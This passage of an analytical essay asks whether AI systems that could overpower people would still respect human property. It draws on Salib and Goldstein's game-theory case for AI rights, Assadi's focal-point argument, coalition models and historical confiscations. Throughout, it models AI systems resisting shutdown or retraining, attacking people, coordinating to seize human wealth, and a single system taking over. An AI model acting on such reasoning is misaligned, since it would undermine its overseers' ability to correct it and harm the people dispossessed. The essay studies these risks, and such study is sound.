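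Yet the same post points out that serfdom and slavery were often very profitable for serf and slave owners, which is partly why they lasted so long. A controller interested only in its own income would prefer 90 per cent of an economy of 100 to 40 per cent of an economy of 118.

It is also unclear whether AI managers would suffer from Hayek's problem. Copies of one system could run every factory, read every sensor and share what they learned in seconds, so there would be much less of a gap between what a local manager knows and what a central planner knows. But an economy full of AI systems would be far more complicated than the one Hayek knew, and nobody knows yet whether the ability to plan would grow faster than the amount to plan. Salib and Goldstein, who cite Hayek, think even perfectly benevolent AI systems would gain from using prices to allocate scarce resources.

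Even if Hayek's argument holds for machines, it supports having many separate decision-makers, who need not be human owners. A controller could let thousands of AI managers compete, trade at market prices and keep part of the profit for their own projects, while taking the rest for itself. A farmer who knew her fields better than any machine did would have a stronger claim to protection than a shareholder who knows almost nothing about how the factory runs, but only for as long as she knew more than the machines.

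People know better than anyone else what they want. A controller that cared about pleasing them could use that knowledge, and it could learn a good deal of it by giving them money and watching what they bought, without letting them own the factories.

### Salib and Goldstein on trade between people and AI systems

Olson and Thompson ask how much a stronger party would take. Salib and Goldstein consider a more even contest, between people and AI systems that could win a war against them but might not. Under current law, the developer owns such a system. If the system has its own goals, the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system will want to prevent that. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it, trying to disempower it permanently.

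| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court in which to sue.

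Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. A system could then sell a vaccine for some computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In their example, each trade earns each side 3, while a successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned 5,001, making peace the better choice.

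This sum leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the parties are very patient. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. For that to reach 5,000, δ has to be at least 0.9994. At 0.99, even an endless series is worth only 300. If the two sides trade once a day, 0.9994 corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which is plausible. If they trade once a year, almost nobody is that patient. The numbers are only illustrative, and gains from trade that grew over time would make peace more attractive. But trade has to be frequent or very valuable to make peace the better choice, as they argue it would.

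Even then, peace isn't the only stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while AI systems are still weak, so that people show they mean to cooperate by giving something up. The law would then act as a focal point, leading each side to expect peace from the other. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims both had something to sell and traded with each other for a long time have less conflict between the two groups today.

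Salib and Goldstein say their proposal also needs this in the long run. People without useful skills could still sell land, energy or minerals until they had none left to sell. They would then hold money, which the AI systems would have to keep honouring even though they needed nothing more from its holders. At that point, Salib and Goldstein write, rights for AI systems would stop protecting people unless human work was still valuable.

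Salib and Goldstein suggest some protections that don't depend on people's work. People could build a device that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which might harm AI systems a great deal and people relatively little. Powerful parties might also respect a general rule of property to keep their own holdings safe, regardless of what a shareholder produced. But a system that could win a war with almost no losses, and had no use for human work, would gain nothing from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein concede that granting rights to such a system would make no difference.

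## Would powerful parties protect everyone's property to keep their own safe?

Salib and Goldstein briefly mention that powerful parties might respect a general rule of property because it also protects them. Guive Assadi builds his whole case on this motive in *The case for AI property rights*, which he last edited in January 2026. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he doesn't assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour, and his argument is meant to hold even if people live entirely on income from what they own.

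Suppose a few hundred AI systems do all the work, each with its own factories, money and data centres. Together they could easily take the shareholder's 1,000 shares. But each would then have to consider whether the others might take its property next. Even a system that kept its property would find less to buy, because the others would work and invest less if they thought they might lose the proceeds.

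Assadi calls the security of property a focal point because the AI systems need some rule about who owns what, and the one they start with covers everybody. He says this security doesn't depend on affection, equal strength, shared values, trade or human nature. He argues that respect for large private holdings can't be an instinct, because hunter-gatherers use ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder to make good hunters share their kills. In his view, large societies came to respect property because doing so solves a coordination problem that machines would also have.

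Hume's convention restrained only people who could hurt one another. Assadi tries to extend its protection to people who can't hurt anyone, arguing that the strong would leave them alone because robbing them would weaken the rule that protects the strong from each other.

### Alaska and War Communism

All the property in Alaska, apart from what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they refrain mainly because doing this would destroy trust in property everywhere.

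Shared among some 340 million Americans, $1 trillion would be a one-time gain of about $3,000 each. With so little to gain, almost any reason for restraint would be enough, so the example can't show which reason matters most. Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the AXRP podcast, pointed out that Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight, and that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan. Neither point would apply to AI systems deciding whether to take property from people who produce nothing.

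Assadi's historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' crops and abolished private trade. According to the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. A civil war was also under way, so the policy can't account for all of this. Moreover, the Bolsheviks took from producers, who then produced less, as Thompson's model would predict. Assadi needs a case in which a government took property only from people who produced nothing, and producers still became afraid of losing theirs.

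Assadi imagines AI systems reasoning like Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote "First they came for". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and turned against the regime only when it went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His story supports the claim that persecution spreads, but it also shows that people who aren't yet targets often fail to see this coming. AI systems with better foresight might avoid his mistake, but they would also be better at telling when property seizures would stop before reaching them.

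### Earlier versions of the argument

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in 2009, in the Overcoming Bias post *Prefer law to values*. He had just been to a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important to give future robots the right values. Hanson compared people living among far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in, who would look for low prices, people they liked and little risk of robbery rather than research the inhabitants' values. If the robots keep the peace with people through the same law that they use among themselves, Hanson thought, people's savings should buy them a comfortable life in a very rich world.

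This argument explains why people should want a shared law, but not why robots would want one. A country can have excellent courts for its citizens and none for foreigners. A commenter on Hanson's post wrote that a shared law would also need effective ways to prevent centralised power.

Patel makes a related comparison in a post on how AI systems might come to accept human law. Americans with six-figure salaries give up roughly a fifth of their income to old people they have never met, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming outlaws. AI systems might support humanity in the same way. But American pensioners have leverage, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. One commenter replied that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem to be rare or nonexistent.

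Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats defending people's rights against a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the basic version, a ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one. He can rob one group if only its members resist, but he is deterred if both groups would turn on him for robbing either.

Suppose the ruler can take 4 from one of two groups each year, and a group pays 1 to join in resisting him. If he robs one group this year, the other saves 1 by standing by. But if resisting now would stop him permanently, and he would otherwise be equally likely to rob either group each year, resistance saves each group an average of 2 a year from next year on. With a discount factor of δ, that is worth 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/3. So even fairly impatient groups would defend each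 other.

A clever ruler would rob the same group every year and share the proceeds with the other group, which would then have no reason to resist. Weingast argues that such differences between groups make it hard for citizens to coordinate resistance without some central device, such as a constitution that specifies which acts to resist. Where citizens do coordinate, the ruler respects the limits on his power out of self-interest.

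AI systems might defend one another's property in this way against the strongest among them. But in Weingast's model, one group defends another because it may need that group's help later, and human shareholders with no leverage could not help. Assadi therefore has to show that AI systems would treat an attack on people's property as a threat to their own.

### Giving AI systems property

Assadi wants AI systems to own property so that they would have something to lose if property law collapsed. He told Filan that he meant systems with persistent desires, not models like Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable. Such systems could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own, such as land, shares or bonds. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could then work, invest and buy them, and it would have to weigh that option against a revolt that might fail.

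Assadi also thinks that denying AI systems rights would encourage them to unite against people. He points to slave revolts, which have often ended in massacres of free people.

Filan asked why any company would pay to build a machine that keeps its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would train systems that choose to hand their wages over, so the better a company was at aligning its systems (giving them the goals it intends), the more it would earn. Alternatively, the law could give the company a share of each system's income. If nobody knew how to build systems that would pay their makers back, companies would have little reason to build them, and Assadi accepts that his proposal would then work as a pause.

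Filan objected that a company able to train a machine to give away its income could train it to do anything else people wanted, including leaving their property alone. Assadi replied that the first AI systems may be easy to align, but values will drift as later generations replace them. He wants property rights to protect people once alignment no longer does. Those rights would therefore have to constrain the AI systems least like the ones people first built.

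The proposal also has the drawback that AI systems could come to own most of the world's property. Assadi expects this to happen whatever people do, since AI systems will earn more and invest what they earn. Zvi thinks they will end up with all the capital if they get property rights, even if everyone goes on respecting people's titles to what they own. The shareholder might keep her $20,000 a year while people's share of the world's wealth shrank to almost nothing. That smaller share would make her safer, because there would be less to gain by robbing people like her.

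### How much there is to gain

Let s be the share of all wealth that belongs to people with no power. Those with power own the rest, 1 − s. If they seize everything the powerless own, and divide it in proportion to what each already has, each of them grows richer by s/(1 − s). The cost is a chance q that the seizure sets a precedent and that they later lose everything too. For a power-holder that cares only about its expected wealth and would otherwise be safe, seizing pays when

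(1 − q) / (1 − s) > 1,

which simplifies to q < s. Fear of precedent therefore protects the powerless only if the added chance of ruin is larger than their share of the wealth.

| Share owned by the powerless | Gain to each power-holder from seizing it | Chance of ruin needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 1,900% | 95% |

A smaller chance of ruin would deter a power-holder that especially feared losing everything, or one whose seizure would do other damage. If the powerless owned 5 per cent of all wealth, for example, and seizing it frightened investors into cutting back so much that everyone's wealth permanently fell by 3 per cent, a 2.1 per cent chance of ruin would be enough.

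The bottom row describes the most dangerous time. People own nearly everything today, and if AI systems became strong enough to take it while that was still true, no plausible fear of setting a precedent would stop them. Zvi expects them to seize human property at some point if people are not losing their wealth fast enough. Assadi's argument is much stronger if AI systems already own most things by the time they could take the rest.

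The temptation is larger for a power-holder acting alone. Suppose ten equally rich AI systems own 95 per cent of everything, or 9.5 per cent each. If one seized the remaining 5 per cent for itself, it would become 53 per cent richer, and it would take a 34 per cent chance of ruin to deter it. It might also worry that another system would seize the 5 per cent first.

Filan raised a version of this problem in which no AI system has a good reason to rob people, but each has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing it anyway, and after the first theft the others have less reason to hold back. If 100 systems decide independently, the chance that at least one of them starts is 39 per cent. With 1,000 systems it is over 99 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AI systems might police one another to protect the system of property. His argument needs many separate AI systems,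 but adding more also raises the chance that one of them starts stealing.

### Coalitions that expel their weakest members

In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin developed a model that can test Assadi's idea. In the model, any members of a ruling group who together have more than half of its power can expel the rest and take their share. Nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next, so members look ahead and refuse to join an expulsion that would lead to their own.

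Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so no single member has more than half, but any two do. If 4 and 5 expel 3, the total falls to 9, and the member with 5 then has more than half and can expel the member with 4. The member with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason, so all three stay. The others keep the weakest member because expelling him would leave one of them open to expulsion, not because they like him or fear him alone. This is very close to what Assadi has in mind.

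If a fourth member with a power of 0.1 joins, the other three have 12 out of 12.1, so they can expel him. Afterwards they are the same stable group of three as before, and none of them is any less safe. Each could work this out in advance, so fear of being expelled next would not lead them to protect the fourth member.

A weak member can be safe if its power tips the balance between two stronger rivals. Suppose three members have powers of 5, 4.95 and 0.1. The strongest has just under half of the total, 10.05. If the two strong members expelled the weak one, the strongest would have more than half of what remained and could expel the second. The second therefore has a strong reason to protect the weakest.

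But someone with no power at all is never safe in this model, however many members there are and however power is divided among them. Adding him changes no majority, so whichever group would have been stable without him can expel him and stay stable. If full automation left shareholders with a small amount of leverage, their safety would depend on how evenly the strong were matched, but with no leverage they would be unsafe regardless.

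The model leaves out some of what Assadi relies on. It assumes that expulsion has no downside for the members who carry it out, that all members know each other's power, and that power changes only through expulsions. Members judge each case without regard to precedent. If a member expected his power to fall from 3 to 0.1, protecting the weak today wouldn't save him later, because the others would expel him anyway. It would help him only if the group came to believe in a general rule against expulsion and kept to it even when breaking it would benefit them.

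### Would AI systems expect to become useless?

Filan pressed Assadi on why any AI system would see itself in the position of a human shareholder. Assadi described three grades of AI system, from A, the least capable, through B to C, the most capable. Filan thought the A systems had no reason to worry when the B and C systems took people's property, as long as the A systems did useful work and people didn't, since AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing.

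Assadi replied that the A systems will eventually be obsolete too, and will have savings by then. A norm that lets others liquidate the useless is bad for anyone who expects to become useless. Even the C systems might choose not to rob people, because doing so could provoke "a sort of general strike" by the weaker systems, which would at least demand higher wages.

Filan then imagined that the best systems did 60 per cent of the work and the weaker ones 40 per cent. The best could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas a human conqueror can't fill captured land with copies of himself. Assadi answered that the weaker systems might wreck their own data centres first. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the conquerors would have to build replacements. In this argument, the weaker systems have leverage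 that people lack, so people are safe only as long as some party with leverage thinks it could end up in their position.

Whether the weaker systems would rob people depends a good deal on how far ahead they look. Suppose a system with a steady income and an annual discount factor of 0.95 expects to be obsolete in 20 years. Income after that date makes up about 36 per cent of the present value of everything it has. If robbing people now raised its chance of losing that income by 10 percentage points, its expected loss would be about 3.6 per cent of its wealth, which is less than the 5.3 per cent it would gain if people owned a twentieth of everything.

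AI systems might not expect to become obsolete. Filan suggested that engineers could design them for easy upgrading, and Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. He thinks people could plausibly be modified for a very long time and stay useful. But if machines were much easier to upgrade than people, an old system could move its memories and bank account into a new model every few years. Such systems would have little in common with a permanently unemployed shareholder, so Assadi's main reason for them to protect her property would no longer apply.

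### A clear rule that leaves people out

A rule can exclude people and still be clear. "Property for AI systems only" is about as simple as the present rule, and any machine could tell who was covered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this objection in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn thinks he is a thief. One AI system could watch another take people's property and still trust it with its own, much as Hart's slave owners respected one another's rights.

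Assadi lists this rule as one of three possible rivals to the present system. He argues that most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and he sees no reason for AI systems to band together as AI systems. Coalitions that mix people and machines seem as natural to him, and current models don't have an especially alien culture. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI systems will be hostile to people from the start. It is weaker against the temptation in the table, because AI systems that had never thought of themselves as one side could still agree on this dividing line once they saw what they would gain.

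*If Anyone Builds It* also points out that people never extended property law to animals such as the dodo, and that the few laws protecting pets and ecosystems reflect human tastes. Assadi answers with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean pipes. Humans can understand offers, so AI systems could extend property rights to them.

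Filan replied that AI systems may invent ways of cooperating that people can't understand, just as ants can't understand a contract. Assadi answered that a man who sells ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. But the ice cream seller has courts and police to protect him, and Amazon doesn't control them. Without them, he would be in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, where he would keep his cart only if Amazon didn't want it.

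Pigs are a harder case for Assadi's argument that the strong spare the weak because they fear someone stronger still. Filan argued that animals have some grasp of not wanting to die, and that people don't try to set a good example for future AI by sparing pigs. Assadi said that most people have never thought about what AI might do to them, whereas AI systems will know that stronger ones are coming. He also said that animals don't respect the lives of others, so nobody owes them the same. Filan pointed out that this second reply doesn't fit Assadi's argument, which doesn't depend on how the weak behave.

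People who work on AI risk have thought more than almost anyone about minds stronger than our own. Filan's impression is that vegetarianism is more common among them than in the general population, but that vegetarians are not a majority. If that is right, it suggests that even people who expect to be the weaker party one day don't feel much pressure to set a good precedent in how they treat animals, though perhaps few of them believe that AI systems will look to human behaviour for guidance. Assadi, however, said that he might reconsider his own diet.

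Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and control of the big decisions. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power, although nobody could say when or how. The comparison is unfair to people in one way, since a shareholder, unlike a mouse, can read a contract and complain when someone breaks it. It also leaves out Assadi's main point. If the residents' own titles came from the same registry as the mice's, they might hesitate to discredit the registry, but they could still remove the mice's titles from it.

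### Do AI systems need precedents to trust each other?

People judge whether someone will steal from them partly by whether he has stolen from others. AI systems might have better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in If Anyone Builds It that these systems could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two systems could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent them. A system could then take people's property and prove to other systems that it would never take theirs. People couldn't make such deals, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

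Assadi doubts that coordination will ever be so easy. Bargains can fail even between perfectly rational parties, either because each side hides what it knows or because neither can guarantee that it will keep its word later. AI systems built on neural networks can't fully understand their own workings, so they would learn less about each other from swapping code than one might expect. An AI that two parties built together to enforce a treaty could contain a back door hidden by one of them, and a less sophisticated party might not know how to look for it. He expects AI systems to cooperate better than people do, but still to rely on past behaviour to predict what others will do.

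That seems right about the neural networks of 2026. But AI systems wouldn't need perfect trust to exclude people. They would only need to believe a promise that whoever robbed people would leave machines alone. Suppose people own 5 per cent of everything and a seizure carries a 10 per cent chance of ruin for those who take part. By the earlier rule, that risk is enough to deter them. If partial inspection cut the risk to 1 per cent, it would deter them only once people's share had fallen below 1 per cent. Better inspection might also help AI systems catch thieves, but that would help people only if those systems counted taking from people as theft.

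### One dominant system, or many that change gradually

Assadi concedes that none of this would deter theft by a single AI system that had surpassed everyone else. Nobody would be left to learn a lesson from it, and the system wouldn't need anyone else's economy. He thinks a system could get that far ahead through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without new chips. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

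Assadi calls the existing estimates of r extremely noisy and gives roughly even odds that it has recently been above 1 for AI. But those estimates come from years when companies were also adding chips and data. In an explosion, the number of chips would stay fixed and the machines would have to generate their own data, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent.

A single controller could also emerge without an explosion. A government or company could gain control of all the most capable systems. Separate AI systems could also agree to build one successor that combined their goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Assadi's figure of 5 to 10 per cent doesn't cover either possibility.

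His argument also requires the change to be gradual, and he expects it to be, because AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. He wrote around the turn of 2026 that the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. AI systems with such gaps need people for a while, and in that time the systems could acquire property and come to depend on the law that protects it. But these gaps can close quickly, and a company that closed them would have no reason to wait for its systems to build up savings.

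Patel gives another reason to expect AI systems to join the human economy first. People start out with the chips, the factories and the electricity contracts, so an AI system that tried to build its own civilisation separately would fall behind those that leased what they needed from people. This gives people leverage, but only until machines have built enough factories of their own.

Assadi told Filan that he puts the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if governments adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He still expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property. He is therefore much more confident that people would avoid total ruin than that any particular shareholder would keep her dividends.

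Many separate power-holders seem necessary for Assadi's argument, but the coalition model shows that they aren't enough. Robbing people must also make some of the power-holders themselves less safe. That is most likely if AI systems expect to become obsolete, can't easily prove their intentions to one another, and already own most of the wealth. The first two conditions depend on technology that nobody has built yet. The third could happen under Assadi's proposal, but only if AI systems grow rich before they grow strong enough to take what they want.

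Financial ties between people and AI systems might also make people harder to exclude. If an AI system had lent the shareholder money against her 1,000 shares, it would lose its collateral as soon as they were cancelled, regardless of any precedent this set. Millions of such loans would give AI systems a direct financial interest in protecting people's property. But a coalition that wanted the shares could seize them, repay the lenders out of what it took, and keep the rest.

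## What has happened to people who lost the power to defend what they had?

For more than 150 years after the Norman Conquest, the kings of England protected the wealth of Jewish moneylenders, who could not have resisted them, because the lenders paid heavy taxes. In the thirteenth century the kings found other sources of money and took nearly everything the lenders had. Other groups have also lost whatever had discouraged people from taking their property, and some kept it anyway. These cases aren't a fair sample, because historians write more about confiscations than about years when nobody confiscated anything. But they suggest which kinds of leverage mattered and how long people kept their property without it.

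### Jewish lenders in medieval England

The medieval Church forbade Christians to charge interest. Jews could lend to Christians, and English kings barred them from almost every other business. The kings could seize the lenders' bonds (borrowers' written promises to repay) but usually left them alone. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, argues that this was because a king who seized a bond could collect the debt but, as a Christian, could not go on lending at interest. If he left the lenders in business, they charged about 43 per cent a year and he taxed the profit.

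From the 1190s, royal officials made lenders register their loans and kept a copy of each in a chest with three locks. These records made the debts easier to enforce and to tax. By one estimate, the lenders paid the king about £3,000 a year in the late twelfth century, a seventh of his revenue, though the historian Robert Stacey thought a seventh was an overestimate.

In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the movable goods of England's Jews, and the taxes that followed ruined the community within about 20 years. In 1290 Edward I expelled those who remained. Italian lenders had begun working in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. Barzel argues that once borrowers could go to the Italians, Jewish lenders could earn less for the king, so he gained more by taking their capital than by taxing it. A Jewish lender could not have saved his wealth by becoming a Christian,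 because converts could no longer charge interest and the king took their property.

Barzel calls his evidence "rather spotty", and he couldn't explain why the Italians felt safe. Their safety didn't last, since Edward seized the assets of his Italian bankers, the Riccardi, in 1294. Stacey's account of the expulsion gives Parliament a larger role. In 1290 Parliament granted Edward a tax that raised about £116,000, nearly 40 times what the Jews had once paid in a year, and many of the knights who agreed to it wanted the Jewish lenders gone. So the lenders lost their last protection partly because people with leverage used it against them.

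### Native American land

In 1790 the United States had almost no army and feared an invasion from British Canada, and Native nations could side with its enemies. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war over a few squatters' settlements would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth. The government therefore bought land by treaty. It ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian Magazine's *1871*.

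Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, use the relative costs of fighting and bargaining to explain why battles with Native Americans replaced treaties. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarizes their data. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties stopped. Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army that the government built up from the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on a local militia. With a standing army, they could lobby for soldiers whom other people paid. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* draws a second reason from the model. Land claims were less clear on the Plains, where people followed the bison,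 and so were harder to bargain over.

However, the number of battles is a poor measure of what the owners lost, because a sale under threat counts as peaceful trade. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used the language of about 600 treaties and later agreements to rate each from mild to harsh. Terms became harsher in the 1820s, when battles were still rare, and changed little after Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. *Reservations and Federal Power* attributes that decision mainly to resentment in the House of Representatives at paying for treaties it had no say in. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military strength to push down the price of land. The bargaining models predict this result when one side is sure to win.

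The Cherokee lost their land despite having legal title to it. They had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. Georgia wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold there. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. Three years later a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty of removal that their own government rejected. In 1838 the army began to march about 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

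Assadi argues that this was a bad bargain for the United States, because other nations then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars that followed were expensive. He may be right, but this didn't stop Jackson. Assadi's argument also requires that the precedent frighten citizens who owned property, and it didn't. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery, and Americans went on buying, mortgaging and improving land as before. Citizens' titles grew more secure in the same decades that their government took most of a continent from people it did not count as citizens. That is strong evidence that a property system can exclude a weak group and still work well for everyone else.

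Some Native people were able to stay where they lived. In Michigan, where fewer settlers wanted the land, only 651 of roughly 8,000 moved west. By 1850 about 6,000 lived on reservations or on land that some had bought at government auctions with money from earlier sales. But holding land under the same title as one's neighbours did not always protect it. From 1887 the government divided many reservations into private plots and sold what it called the surplus. By 1934 sales, debts, taxes and fraud had cut the land in Native hands from about 138 million acres to about 48 million.

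### Tasmania and the Indian princes

Assadi thinks Tasmania is the clearest case in which taking everything served the takers' interests. Britain settled the island in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. By the mid-1830s war and disease had killed nearly all of them, and the colonial government had moved about 200 survivors to a smaller island, where most soon died. The colonists wanted pasture for sheep, and convicts did their work, so they had almost nothing to gain from trading with the Aboriginal people. The Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, but this made the government more determined to remove them.

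The government's agent George Augustus Robinson talked most of the last surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians into leaving, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made a bargain that would let them return. Assadi therefore overstates the case in writing that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Some women also survived on islands to the north, among seal hunters who had often abducted them and who relied on their skills. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from these women.

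Cattle farmers in northern Australia, by contrast, needed Aboriginal stockmen, and let whole communities stay on land the farmers had taken. In the late 1960s the stockmen won equal wages, while fences and helicopters were reducing the need for their work. Many farmers then sent the communities away. Aboriginal people had few votes and little economic leverage, yet in 1976 the Australian parliament passed a law that has since returned about half of the Northern Territory to Aboriginal owners. Much of it was land that few others wanted.

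India's princes lost their position more gently. After the revolt of 1857, Britain needed allies in India and left the princes in charge of about two-fifths of the territory. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The new Indian government then absorbed their states and promised the princes tax-free annual payments, which it wrote into the constitution. In 1970 the president tried to end the princes' status by decree, but the Supreme Court struck it down. The next year Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments, which only the princes received. They kept many of their palaces and private fortunes, which depended on the same laws as everyone else's property.

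### Foreign-owned firms in the 1960s and 1970s

European powers once sent warships to protect their citizens' investments abroad. That protection was weakening by 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal and had to withdraw under American pressure. Seizures of foreign-owned firms followed. Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of forced divestment between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries. The annual number peaked at 83 in 1975. Michael Minor later extended the count and found only a few a year in the early 1980s and none from 1987 to 1992.

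Owners had also lost another kind of leverage. Mining companies, like investors in data centres, had the most bargaining power before they built anything. Raymond Vernon pointed out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a government needs a mining company much less once the company has dug the mine and trained local staff. Firms whose technology kept changing, or that sold through their own networks abroad, were safer than firms that had only a mine.

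Kobrin and Minor give several reasons for the decline after 1975. Governments had already taken many of the oilfields and mines they most wanted. Their officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign firms, so they could get much of the money without running the business. In the 1980s, debt crises left poor countries desperate for new investment. In a 2011 study of the oil industry, Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that governments were more likely to nationalise when prices were high and institutions were weak, which suggests that governments were still tempted to do so.

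Owners today can often take a government to international arbitration, but someone still has to enforce the award. In 2019 ConocoPhillips won about $8.7 billion for oil projects that Venezuela had seized in 2007, and then had to pursue Venezuelan assets through other countries' courts. A controller that held nothing outside its own territory, or had no reason to fear any foreign court, could ignore such an award.

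### Landed families after industrialisation

Europe's landowners are the most encouraging case for people who expect to live from property. Erik Bengtsson and colleagues studied the inventories that Swedish officials drew up when nobles died. In 1750 the nobility made up less than 0.5 per cent of the population and held 29 per cent of private wealth. By 1900 their advantage had shrunk and a large minority were no richer than the average Swede, but some of the great landowning families still had the biggest fortunes in the country. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton studied British wills from 1858 to 2018 and found that the wealth of titled families fell for much of the twentieth century and recovered strongly after about 1980.

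These families were slow to lose their power. British landowners could block most laws in the House of Lords until 1911, and the new industrialists also wanted secure property. Even in Ireland, where tenants had become strong enough to force a change, the government lent them the money to buy their farms, and from 1903 it paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus on top of the price. Families who faced a revolution did much worse. Russian nobles who still owned great estates in October 1917 had no legal claim to them by the end of the year.

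The grandchildren of Chinese landlords and rich peasants, whose land the Communists had taken, earned about 16 per cent more than other people of their age, according to *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020) by Alberto Alesina and colleagues. The grandparents had lost the land but passed on attitudes to work and education that raised the grandchildren's earnings once markets returned. Shareholders who lost their wealth under full automation could pass on the same attitudes, but their descendants would not earn more as a result, because no employer would pay for human work.

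### Retired people

About one in eight Americans is 70 or older, and this group holds roughly 30 per cent of household wealth, according to Federal Reserve figures. Few of them could physically defend their property, and most no longer work. Yet younger people protect their savings and also pay for their pensions, partly because older people vote at higher rates. In 2024 about three-quarters of American citizens over 65 said they had voted, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

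Hyperinflation in 1922 and 1923 destroyed the value of German savers' bonds, mortgages and bank deposits within about 18 months, although the savers still legally owned them. Many elderly people who had lived on the interest became poor. Savers could still vote and go to court. Judges ruled that debtors couldn't pay off old mortgages in worthless money, and in 1925 a new law restored 25 per cent of the original value of most mortgages. Holders of government bonds, whose debtor was the state, got much less back.

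Old people without such protection can be in danger even from their relatives. In *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), Edward Miguel found that murders of supposed witches in a rural district of Tanzania roughly doubled in years of drought or flood, while other murders did not increase. The victims were mostly elderly women, usually killed by relatives. The extra killings happened when families were short of food, a pressure that a rich controller would not face. Still, they are a reason not to assume that human nature alone keeps old people safe in rich democracies.

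### States that live from oil

A government funded by oil depends less on taxing its people, which is why Drago and Laine compared AI with oil. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that since about 1980 oil states have been 50 per cent more likely than others to have authoritarian governments, and more than twice as likely to have civil wars. He thinks oil states are less democratic because rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and spend heavily, so fewer people demand a say in government.

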